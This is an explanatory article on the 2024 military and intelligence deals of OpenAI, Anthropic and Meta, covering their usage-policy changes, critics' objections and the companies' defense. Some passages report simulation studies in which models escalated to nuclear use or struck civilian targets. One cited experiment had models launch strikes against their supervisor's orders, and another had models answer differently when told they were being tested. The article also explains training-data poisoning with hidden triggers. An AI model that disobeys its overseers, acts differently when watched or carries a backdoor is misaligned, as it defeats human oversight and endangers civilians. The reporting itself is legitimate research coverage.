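# The dispute over AI companies' 2024 military and intelligence partnerships

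## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta changed in 2024

In 2024, three American AI companies opened their models to US military and intelligence agencies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, deleted a ban on military use from its rules in January and joined the defense contractor Anduril in a counter-drone project in December. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote exceptions for intelligence agencies into its contracts in June and made Claude available on a government system for secret data in November. Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered its Llama models to defense agencies and their contractors, also in November. Critics said that companies founded or marketed on safety were abandoning their missions. The companies answered that democracies need the best AI and that their terms ruled out the worst uses. Much of the argument depends on what those terms were, but the public record consists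 mostly of policy pages and press releases, which give less detail than the contracts would.

A usage policy is a company's published list of what customers may and may not do with its models. Kevin Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers. Developers make these policies binding through their terms of service or a model's license, and can limit or ban the accounts of customers who break them. The company writes the policy alone and can rewrite it. It can also sign a contract that lets one customer do something the policy forbids to everyone else. Klyman pointed out that regulators and the public may not know about such an exception and may still believe that the posted policy covers every use. Only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies.

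How well a company can enforce its usage policy also depends on where the model runs. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models on servers that they or a cloud partner control, so somebody can watch for misuse and cut a user off. Llama is an open-weight model, though Meta calls it "open source". Anyone can download its trained parameters and run them, and Meta has no way to see or stop a use. A company's ordinary monitoring also does not reach by default into classified networks, which are closed government computer systems for secret data.

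### OpenAI drops "military and warfare", 10 January

Until 10 January, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The rewritten policy told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) made it public that week.

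OpenAI dropped its ban on military work as such but kept its ban on weapons, which on paper it widened to cover using them as well as developing them. The old wording had seemingly barred an army from using ChatGPT for anything official, whereas the new wording let it have the model write code or process procurement orders, so long as nobody used it to cause harm. It was unclear what counted as harm. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, declined to tell The Intercept whether the word covered all military use, but said OpenAI banned any use of its technology, "including by the military", to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems.

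OpenAI gave two reasons. The first was that it wanted a "clearer" and "more readable" document, with broad principles that ordinary users could remember now that they could build their own chatbots. The changelog on OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still gives only this reason, in a one-line entry for 10 January 2024 about clarity and "service-specific guidance". Felix gave the second reason in a later email, saying that OpenAI was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity tools. OpenAI said in a fuller statement, in Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* (2024), that the tools were meant to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and that it was unsure whether its old ban on "military" use allowed such work. It also listed "communications surveillance" among the things its policy still forbade.

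OpenAI's work with DARPA explains the change better than the aim of making the policy clearer. The company could have clarified the policy without removing the ban on "military and warfare", but it could hardly have kept that ban while partnering with a Pentagon agency.

### The Microsoft route

The Pentagon could already get OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software. Microsoft opened the models to government customers on 7 June 2023, seven months before the ban ended. In *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* (2023), it offered GPT-4 and GPT-3 to federal, state and local bodies through its Azure cloud. The same week, a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed for DefenseScoop's *AI models will soon be trained* (2023) that the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's repository for the research it funds,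 was working with Microsoft on AI tools for the center's data. DefenseScoop reported that the center was set to experiment with the new service.

In March 2026 WIRED, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Pentagon had experimented with Azure OpenAI in 2023 while OpenAI's ban was in effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* (2026), a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government in 2023. The spokesperson did not say when the Pentagon got access, and added that Microsoft's own terms of service applied.

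According to Microsoft, the Pentagon was its own customer and OpenAI's ban did not apply, so perhaps nobody broke a rule. If so, the ban had always been narrower than its wording suggested. Klyman had noted that outsiders could not tell how far agreements with cloud providers altered a developer's policy, and this was an example.

Microsoft also controlled the records of customers' prompts and the model's answers. Customers who met extra conditions could ask it to stop storing them, and Microsoft recommended that government customers do so.

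Microsoft expanded its efforts to supply OpenAI's models to the U.S. government after January 2024. In May, DefenseScoop reported that Microsoft had placed GPT-4 in a top-secret cloud for the Pentagon, isolated from outside networks. Microsoft told WIRED that the service was not approved for top-secret work until 2025, so it seems to have been installed well before its use was authorized. In August, Microsoft joined with Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defense and intelligence contracts, to offer AI services in classified environments. GPT-4 was central to that arrangement, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024).

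### Anthropic's exceptions for intelligence work, June

Anthropic kept its public prohibitions, but its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June, allowed it to sign contracts with certain governments that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities". The contract's restrictions and safeguards had to be adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". Anthropic has kept this clause in its 2026 policy.

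The same month, Anthropic announced that its Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet models were available in Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies and in GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government work. It also described the first exceptions to its usage restrictions. "Carefully selected" agencies, which it did not name, could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. All other restrictions remained, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied only to models at level 2 of Anthropic's scale of model risk.

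Anthropic's ban on domestic surveillance has to be inferred from two texts, since that announcement does not mention it by name. The exception covered only *foreign* intelligence, and the general policy, which otherwise still applied, prohibited tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent. The same line of the policy banned facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications". A broad reading of that last phrase would rule out much of what an army would want from a language model. Because the phrase appears in a list about tracking individuals, it could also be read more narrowly, and Anthropic did not say which reading it intended.

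In its general policy, Anthropic also promised "detections and monitoring" by its own staff, but it did not explain whether these worked inside an intelligence agency's cloud.

### Meta opens Llama to defense contractors, 4 November

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in a blog post, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024). He wrote that Meta was making Llama available to US agencies, including those working on defense and national security, and to the companies that supply them. He named fourteen partners, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril, Palantir, Booz Allen, Scale AI and the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. According to NDTV, a Meta spokesperson said the offer extended to similar agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

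Some of the uses were routine. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster, and Lockheed Martin was using it to generate code and analyze data. Clegg also mentioned logistics, tracing terrorist financing and cyber defense. Scale AI, by contrast, was adapting Llama for national security teams, for missions "such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". The result was Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* (2024).

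This conflicted with Meta's own license terms. The *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 prohibits using the model for activities that risk death or bodily harm, and its first examples are "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The same clause covers anything subject to US arms-export rules, and the next covers guns and illegal weapons, "including weapon development". Meta kept the ban for everyone else and repeated the wording in the 2025 *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*.

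Clegg did not mention the ban in his post or say which parts of it still applied to the agencies and contractors that Meta had allowed to use Llama. He wrote that countries using AI for national security have a responsibility to do so ethically and in line with international law, which puts the duty on the user. Unlike Anthropic, Meta did not publish a list of what its exceptions still prohibited, so nobody outside the company can say whether, for instance, a contractor could use Llama to help design a weapon.

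A list would have been hard to enforce anyway. Three days before Clegg's post, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had built a military chatbot on Llama 2. They expected it to be used for intelligence analysis, strategic planning and command decisions, according to GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* (2024). Meta's terms forbade this use but did not prevent it. Meta also gained no view of its approved partners' work, since agencies could run the model on their own machines. IBM, for example, was supplying Llama to national security agencies in data centers the agencies managed themselves.

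### Claude on Palantir's secret-level platform, 7 November

Three days after Meta's announcement, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) said they would provide Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. Anthropic supplied the Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and AWS supplied the underlying cloud and SageMaker, its service for running AI models. Palantir supplied the accredited environment in which the system ran and its AI Platform, the software through which officials would use the models. The companies described the arrangement in a joint release, *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (Business Wire, 2024), and said Claude had been accessible on the platform since earlier that month.

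The environment held the Pentagon's Impact Level 6 accreditation, which covers cloud systems with data classified up to "secret", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024). Palantir called itself the first industry partner to bring Claude into classified environments.

The companies described the permitted uses in general terms: processing large amounts of complex data, finding patterns and trends, reviewing documents, and helping officials decide in "time-sensitive situations while preserving their decision-making authorities". The phrase about preserving officials' authority is the closest the release comes to a limit. The companies mentioned neither Anthropic's usage policy nor its June exceptions. In June Anthropic had written about selected agencies doing foreign intelligence analysis, but the new offer included defense agencies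 and their operations. If the June terms carried over, as Anthropic's earlier promise that all other restrictions remained suggests, weapons work and other restricted uses were still prohibited. A defense official could then have Claude summarize reports but not help design a missile. The companies did not confirm this in the release, or say whether Anthropic could see how agencies used Claude inside Palantir's environment.

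### OpenAI and Anduril, 4 December

OpenAI's deal was narrower and closer to combat. Anduril makes military hardware and Lattice, a software platform that gathers battlefield data for human operators. The companies agreed to improve the systems that protect US and allied troops from drones, so they could detect, assess and respond to "potentially lethal aerial threats" as they arose. OpenAI's models would combine urgent data, reduce operators' workload and help them understand what was in the air. The models would train on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and operations. The release, which ASDNews carried as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), mentions GPT-4o and o1 only as examples of OpenAI's products, so it is unknown which models the project used. The companies did not disclose financial terms. Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone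 defenses?* (2024) suggested a link with a $100 million Pentagon contract that Anduril had just won to handle battlefield data, and noted that the Pentagon was already testing Lattice in the Pacific and the Middle East.

The usual description of the deal as limited to defense against drones comes more from OpenAI's statements than from the announcement itself. When employees asked how the company would prevent its technology from being used against manned aircraft, OpenAI's leaders replied that the work concerned defensive systems only, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* (2024). A spokesperson told MIT Technology Review, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Lethal Tech*, that the partnership was consistent with OpenAI's policies and did not involve building "systems designed to harm others". The joint release, however, describes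 counter-drone systems as the "focus", includes "legacy manned platforms" among the threats that troops face, and rules nothing out. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) called anti-drone work the "initial focus".

The project was also hard to reconcile with the January policy. Felix had said then that the military could not use OpenAI's technology to destroy property or use weapons, and a system that brings down a hostile drone destroys property and arguably uses a weapon. OpenAI could reply that its models would inform an operator rather than fire anything, and that the purpose was to save lives. Both replies depend on judging the use by its aim, which the January wording did not do.

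The terms that the companies made public in 2024 compare as follows.

| Product | Route to the customer | Permitted uses | Remaining bans | Who could observe use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models (January) | OpenAI directly, or Microsoft's Azure cloud | Military work that causes no harm, such as DARPA cybersecurity tools | Developing or using weapons, injuring people, destroying property, communications surveillance | OpenAI on its own service; Microsoft on Azure, unless it had agreed to switch logging off |
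| Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet (June) | Amazon's clouds for government and intelligence agencies | Foreign intelligence analysis by selected agencies | Weapons, disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, tracking people without consent | Anthropic under its general policy; arrangements inside agencies undisclosed |
| Llama (4 November) | Download, or contractors such as Scale AI and Lockheed Martin | Maintenance, logistics, coding, cyber defense, "planning operations" | None published for approved users | The agency or contractor running the model; not Meta |
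| Claude 3 and 3.5 (7 November) | Palantir's platform on AWS, at Impact Level 6 | Data analysis, document review, support for officials' decisions | None in the release; the June bans if those terms carried over | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI models, unspecified (4 December) | Anduril's systems and Lattice software | Detecting, assessing and responding to aerial threats | The January bans; defensive use only, by OpenAI's account | Undisclosed |

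## The critics' case against the partnerships

Critics objected to the 2024 deals on four grounds. Some said that companies which had promoted themselves as careful were drifting from their missions. Engineers and policy researchers said that language models make too many mistakes, and are too easy to tamper with, for work in which a mistake can kill someone. Others said that a company cannot help an army fight and still claim to have nothing to do with weapons. Some people who worry about AI catastrophes thought the deals made one more likely. These arguments are largely independent, so a model that never made a mistake would satisfy the engineers but few of the other critics.

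### Mission drift

The charge of mission drift applies most strongly to Anthropic. According to Scientific American, former OpenAI executives founded the company in 2021 because they thought the industry was not taking safety seriously enough, and they offered Claude as the ethical alternative. The charge hardly applies to Meta, which never presented itself as a safety company.

After the Palantir announcement, some people in the AI safety movement concluded that Anthropic had narrowed its idea of safety. In their view, the company now tried to prevent unintended harm but was willing to help its customers cause harm on purpose. This overstates what Anthropic had given up, because its remaining bans, such as those on weapons design and disinformation, cover deliberate acts. But Anthropic had begun selling to agencies whose work includes deliberate harm, and it was largely trusting them to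 follow those bans.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, objects to effective altruism, the movement around Anthropic, as much as to anything the company did. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them rank runaway AI among the greatest dangers. Gebru has called the movement "a dangerous cult rooted in eugenics". Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter hostile to AI hype, quoted the remark in 2026 when it urged readers not to glorify Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. It complained that effective altruists are obsessed with things like the welfare of AI models. If that is right, Anthropic hardly drifted, because its founders never meant by "safety" what the public took it to mean. But this argument about motives doesn't settle whether the 2024 terms were adequate.

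Anthropic seems to have disappointed an expectation that its own marketing encouraged, which is a fair complaint but a less serious one than breaking a promise. The company is a public benefit corporation, which The Daily Upside's *AI Startup Anthropic to Partner with Palantir, AWS* (2024) explained is a legal form that lets a company pursue a public good as well as shareholder returns. That form does not exclude military customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company will support national defense except in ways "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", a position that leaves plenty of room for intelligence work.

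OpenAI's position is weaker. Its 2018 charter commits it to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, which leaves room for military work that OpenAI regards as protective. But OpenAI had also published a flat ban on "military and warfare", and it deleted the ban without an announcement, letting down anyone who had relied on it. OpenAI was always free to change its usage policy, so this too was not a broken promise. Still, the counter-drone project in December strained even the looser policy of January, and two loosenings in eleven months are roughly what people mean by drift. Between January and December, Fortune wrote that OpenAI had become a very different company from the one its departing employees had joined, though it could not say whether military work had played any part in their leaving.

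### Errors, bias and tampering

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specializes in safety-critical systems, worked at OpenAI as a senior systems safety engineer from late 2020 to mid-2021, according to Briefly's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*. She later wrote a paper with OpenAI researchers that warned about the risk of military use. When OpenAI dropped its ban on such use, Khlaaf told The Intercept that the company had replaced a standard of safety with one of legality, and much of warfare is legal. She expected language models' biases and invented facts to make military operations less precise and increase civilian casualties. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, had also raised doubts in November 2023, saying that most current AI products were not yet "technically mature enough" to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles.

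Shortly before Meta's and Anthropic's November announcements, *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argued at length that policymakers had focused on whether AI might help somebody build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and had neglected surveillance and targeting, where armies already use AI. Sarah Myers West is a director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and Meredith Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal. Anthropic's safeguards are an example, because the risk scale that it used to decide which models could go to intelligence agencies measures the potential for catastrophic misuse and autonomy. A model can be rated low-risk on that scale and still mistake one person for another.

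The critics also argued that commercial models put personal data at risk. Developers train these models on text and images scraped from the web, including details about private people, and attackers can recover some of that data by querying the finished model. A hostile state could therefore use a commercial model to profile or target people whose data it contains. The critics cited as precedent Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that processed personal data to select targets in Gaza and, they wrote, facilitated a significant civilian death toll. They acknowledged that these are not general-purpose language models. Their examples of such models in targeting are mostly proposals and sales pitches. Microsoft had suggested that pictures from OpenAI's image generator could help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield, and the contractor Primer advertised software that writes targeting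 reports automatically. These examples show that vendors wanted to sell models for targeting, but not that GPT-4 or Claude had been used to select a target. Canceling the partnerships also wouldn't stop personal data from leaking, since the same models are on sale to the public.

Their argument about tampering applies more directly to the deals. An attacker can plant poisoned web pages where a developer will scrape them, or join the workers who rate a model's answers during training and deliberately give bad ratings. The finished model may then behave normally until it encounters a trigger. Builders of military systems normally have to document where every component came from, and Khlaaf and her co-authors argued that commercial models have no such record of their data and labor. The US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, had also warned of "inherent security vulnerabilities"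 in commercial models and advised against using them in operations. Khlaaf and her colleagues concluded that armies may have to keep their systems separate from commercial models, which would rule out every 2024 deal. They conceded that a model built only for the military would still make errors and could leak.

Khlaaf raised the issue again in 2025, when the Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In remarks to DefenseScoop, which the AI Now Institute republished, she said that testing a military system normally takes much longer than those awards had allowed, and that the Pentagon had just halved its office for operational testing. She accepted that purely experimental contracts might not need such tests, but the Pentagon had announced these as a way to address "critical national security challenges".

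### What simulated wars can show

In one early experiment, in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf language models act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for imaginary countries. The models came from all three companies and included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at the start and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful actions were more common.

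The best-known experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw only verbal descriptions of them. To imitate the confusion of war, the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, and only the affected side learned that this was an accident.

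At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model used any of the eight actions that gave something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, in any of the 329 turns. GPT-5.2 would have seemed cautious to a tester who saw only the games without a deadline, where it was restrained and lost every time. In games with a deadline, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold every time and won 75% of them.

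All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the games in Payne's study, which has drawn criticism for how it reported them. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. Payne disclosed this, but also wrote that GPT had "proved willing" to escalate to the maximum. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objected to that phrase and noted that both games ended immediately, so GPT-5.2 never had a chance to respond to the accident. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, called Payne's work thoughtful and more careful than most of the headlines about it.

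The game's rules matter more than the three disputed endings. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and enough territory won the game. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. In some scenarios, the player read that the opportunity might not come again. A model that plays such a game to win will escalate, so the 95% figure may reflect the game as much as the models. Payne's better evidence is the contrast between models that played both sides under the same rules. Claude threatened strategic attack in 64% of its games and never launched one, while GPT-5.2's behavior changed with the deadline. But 21 games is a small sample, and the scenarios changed along with the deadlines, so the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate.

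*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) studied how language models choose targets in a conventional conflict, a task closer to the 2024 partnerships than decisions about nuclear war. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 went through 90 simulated crises set in three regions. All three models ordered strikes on civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. A score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The difference between models matters because Scale AI had built its military version of Llama on the same generation as Llama 3.1. But Drinkall tested the public versions and did not claim to predict how a model adapted for an army would behave.

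The natural remedy is to adapt and test a model for the job, but a buyer who tests a model openly may see better conduct than soldiers will get from it later. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Llama 4 Maverick, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, military and civilian deaths, and economic cost. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with an extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, the average answer fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of success was the strongest influence on 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths were the strongest influence on 12 models with it. Chupilkin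 found no deception in this and warned against reading the low scores as proof that the models are safe for military use.

The direct reply to these criticisms is that a person checks the model's work. The companies said in 2024 that officials would keep their authority to decide, and most of the uses they described were reading and summarizing. The reply is a good one for those uses, since an analyst can open the original document. It is weaker for planning. In March 2025 the Pentagon gave Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril a project called Thunderforge, in which language models draft operations plans and play out the options, with human oversight built in. Drinkall pointed out that such a system changes which choices a commander sees, whereas a system that only gathers battlefield data gives a clearer view of the situation. An officer who can reject a bad plan still has no easy way to notice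 that a better one was missing.

Models have become far more accurate since Khlaaf spoke in January 2024, so the complaint that they invent facts is somewhat weaker. But greater accuracy does little to address tampering or unrepresentative tests.

### Whether support can stay clear of weapons

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, would object even to a model that worked perfectly. She told The Intercept that OpenAI's January policy allowed the company to support military operations so long as it defined weapons narrowly. She said it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to a platform for warfighting and deny any involvement in weapons. The command system is part of the weapon, because a missile does nothing until people and machines find a target and pass on an order.

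OpenAI's project with Anduril is a good test of this argument. The companies did not publish the design, but any counter-drone system has to detect, assess and respond to threats, roughly in that order. Sensors pick up an object, and software merges their readings into a single track on an operator's screen. The operator or the software then has to identify the object, which might be an enemy drone, a friendly one, a bird or a piloted aircraft. Somebody then jams the object, shoots it down or leaves it alone.

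A model used for detection does much the same job as a radar. It can still get people killed by discarding a real drone as noise, but it does not direct anyone toward a target. In assessment, the label "hostile" is the reason to shoot, and an operator with only a few seconds to decide will mostly have to rely on it. If the model also recommends a response, the operator may do little more than approve it. So a model can take part in using force well before anyone fires, and it plausibly begins to do so at the assessment step. OpenAI defended the project by its purpose, whereas Suchman's argument concerns the model's role.

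A strong objection to Suchman is that her reasoning has no obvious stopping point. The Intercept observed that even paperwork done with ChatGPT aids an institution "whose main purpose is lethality". By that standard, a company that sells the army spreadsheet software is also in the weapons business. One can accept her premise and still distinguish between uses by asking whether the model's output changes who or what gets hit, and whether a person has time to check it. By this test, summarizing a maintenance manual is clearly acceptable, but it is unclear whether labeling tracks for an air-defense crew is.

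On the day of the Anduril announcement, some OpenAI employees asked for more transparency on the company's internal forums, according to The Decoder, which drew on messages that the Washington Post had reviewed. They doubted that OpenAI could confine its models to defense against drones, and their question about manned aircraft concerned the assessment step. One employee accused the company of playing down what it means to work with a weapons maker, and another worried about OpenAI's reputation, while some supported the deal.

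OpenAI executives argued that the project with Anduril was purely defensive, and that democratically elected governments need the best technology because authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Employees answered that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. In calling the project defensive, executives told staff what OpenAI intended but gave no mechanism for holding Anduril to it, and Anduril was also developing autonomous drones that can carry out lethal attacks. The argument about democratic governments would support offensive work equally well, because it is an argument for helping the military in general.

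OpenAI later tried to address the concern by limiting where its models run. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War*, from 2026, said that the models would run only in the cloud and not on "edge devices", meaning computers on equipment in the field, where they might end up in autonomous weapons. Anthropic's team had already considered that solution and judged that modern military systems blur cloud and edge too much for the distinction to be useful, according to Hvylya's *Nearly 100 OpenAI Employees Back Anthropic's Red Lines*, which relayed a report in The Atlantic. Suchman would presumably agree, since a data center can direct a drone from a thousand miles away.

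### Catastrophic risk

In November 2024, AI safety researchers and others who follow the field argued online about Anthropic's deal with Palantir. Many of them worry most about people losing control of an AI system more capable than humans. They disagreed about whether military work adds to that danger.

One argument against the partnerships concerns the difficulty of controlling very capable AI systems. If today's training methods are hopeless for such systems, it makes little difference whether a model has also worked for an army. But if those methods turn out to be good enough, which the person making the argument considered about 15% likely, a model's behavior depends heavily on what its makers trained it to do. Training it to deceive and kill adversaries is therefore a bad idea in the very cases where things might otherwise go well.

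This fits some of the 2024 deals better than others. Anthropic announced no special training for Claude, and reading intelligence reports is very different from learning to kill. OpenAI planned to train models on Anduril's data about drone threats, and Scale AI had adapted Llama for planning operations. Neither is fully training for lethality, but both are closer to it than a customer's office work is.

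Others feared the deals' effect on people. One commenter argued that engineers in San Francisco had been reluctant to build tools for spying and war, and that once a respected company made such work normal, somebody would end up selling the best surveillance tools to dictators. This is hard to test. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all loosened their terms within a year, but they had the same customer and the same commercial reasons, and would probably have done so without one another's example.

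Another worry was that some autonomous weapons would make it easier to seize power, because a coup normally needs willing soldiers. An AI system that had escaped control could also use these weapons to fight. The person who raised these concerns thought stronger American security might outweigh the danger, and considered such weapons very far from what Anthropic had just agreed to. They also suspected that Anthropic's ban on weapons work was too strict.

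Military AI could also cause a catastrophe by escalating a conflict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues on 12 models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, some of which launched nuclear strikes in simulation against their supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not help. The paper concludes that no method yet exists for verifying that a model will not escalate catastrophically, and that no arms-control agreement could realistically cover such models if armies deployed them now. This is a good reason to keep language models away from nuclear command, but none of the companies had offered them for that use in 2024, so it counts against the partnerships only if one expects them to lead to it.

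Many people in the same discussions were not alarmed. One regular critic of Anthropic thought the deal was basically fine and did not believe that much of the risk from AI comes from military technology or intelligence analysis. The critic worried instead that having the Pentagon as a customer might make Anthropic think less clearly and make it harder for the government and the public to hold the company to account.

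## The companies' national-security defense

The companies made four main claims in response to their critics. Democracies should lead the world in AI, including its military uses. Refusing to supply the Pentagon would achieve little, because it would build its own models or buy them elsewhere. A safety-minded company that supplies the Pentagon gains some influence over how the government uses AI. The permitted uses are defensive or analytical, under officials who answer to an elected government. Nobody at the companies laid out all four claims in one place, but Anthropic, OpenAI and people who work for them relied on some version of each. Meta made a largely separate argument about open-source software.

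The companies argue that democracies should lead in AI and that the Pentagon will get the technology anyway. Their defense depends on both claims together. A person could want democracies to lead and still ask why a company founded on safety has to help, or could expect the Pentagon to get AI anyway and still decline to sell it.

### Democracies should lead

Amodei made the fullest case for democratic leadership in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay he published in October 2024, a month before Anthropic's deal with Palantir. He expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, but he saw no strong reason to think it would favor democracy or peace. He worried that AI might help autocrats, because it makes propaganda and surveillance easier and they rely on both. He therefore argued that democracies would have to work for the outcome they wanted.

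Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use the resulting lead to gain "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it (the carrot). As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same bargain. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the position they held when the Soviet Union fell. He called the strategy his "current guess" and acknowledged that the lead might be temporary.

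Amodei's essay weakens the charge of mission drift, at least against him, because he had publicly made military strength part of his plan before the Palantir deal. But it does little to justify any particular contract. A country can lead in building AI, through its chips and researchers, without its army using language models. Summarizing intelligence reports may be useful, but it falls far short of providing military superiority.

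OpenAI (2024) made a milder case in *OpenAI's approach to AI and national security*, published on 24 October 2024, the day the White House released a memorandum on AI and national security. The company said democracies should keep the lead in AI and that the technology could help them protect people, "deter adversaries" and even prevent conflict. Its examples were mostly peaceful. Besides the DARPA project, they included bioscience work with Los Alamos National Laboratory and the US foreign-aid agency's use of ChatGPT to cut paperwork. Six weeks later, in the Anduril release that ASDNews carried, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company supported "U.S.-led efforts to ensure the technology upholds democratic values" and that the project would protect American military personnel. The two companies also warned in the release that if the United States "cedes ground" to China, it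 could lose the technological edge that underpins its security.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who has run an AI safety research group since 2017, replied to Amodei the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He took "scaling quickly" to mean racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. He argued that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. Nobody yet knows how to control such a system, and Tegmark thought AGI would probably arrive before anyone found out. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark called this one a "suicide race" because whichever side finished first would lose control of what it had built, and everybody would suffer.

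He proposed instead that each country adopt AI safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell any AI that people can control, which he called "tool AI". They would have to hold back AGI until they could quantify its risks, as builders of nuclear reactors must. Once the United States and China each had such rules, they would have a reason to align them and to press other countries to follow.

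Amodei and Tegmark agree that losing control of AI is possible, but they differ on how likely it is and how it compares with the danger of a lasting AI-powered dictatorship. A commenter on Tegmark's essay guessed that Amodei put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 25% and the chance of permanent authoritarianism, if nobody acted to prevent it, at 50 to 75%. The entente strategy would appeal to someone who held those estimates but not to someone who reversed them.

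Tegmark objects to the companies' main business of building ever more capable models, which has little to do with the 2024 partnerships. He counted today's military AI as tool AI, on the grounds that commanders don't want to lose control of their own technology. One could therefore accept everything he wrote and still sell Claude to an intelligence agency. Military contracts matter to his argument only if they help pay for building more capable models or help the companies excuse it.

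A political objection is more troublesome for the partnerships. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, attacked Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies in his later writing, and for handing a powerful technology to the military of a president who had just invaded another country. Even for readers who reject the magazine's view of American foreign policy, the argument for arming democracies depends on how the armed democracy behaves. Amodei recognized this in 2024, when he wrote that even a successful coalition would leave open the struggle between democracy and autocracy inside each country. By January 2026 he had made such conduct a condition. According to The Decoder, his central demand in a new essay was his usual one, that democracies not come to resemble their adversaries through their use of AI.

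### Others would supply the military anyway

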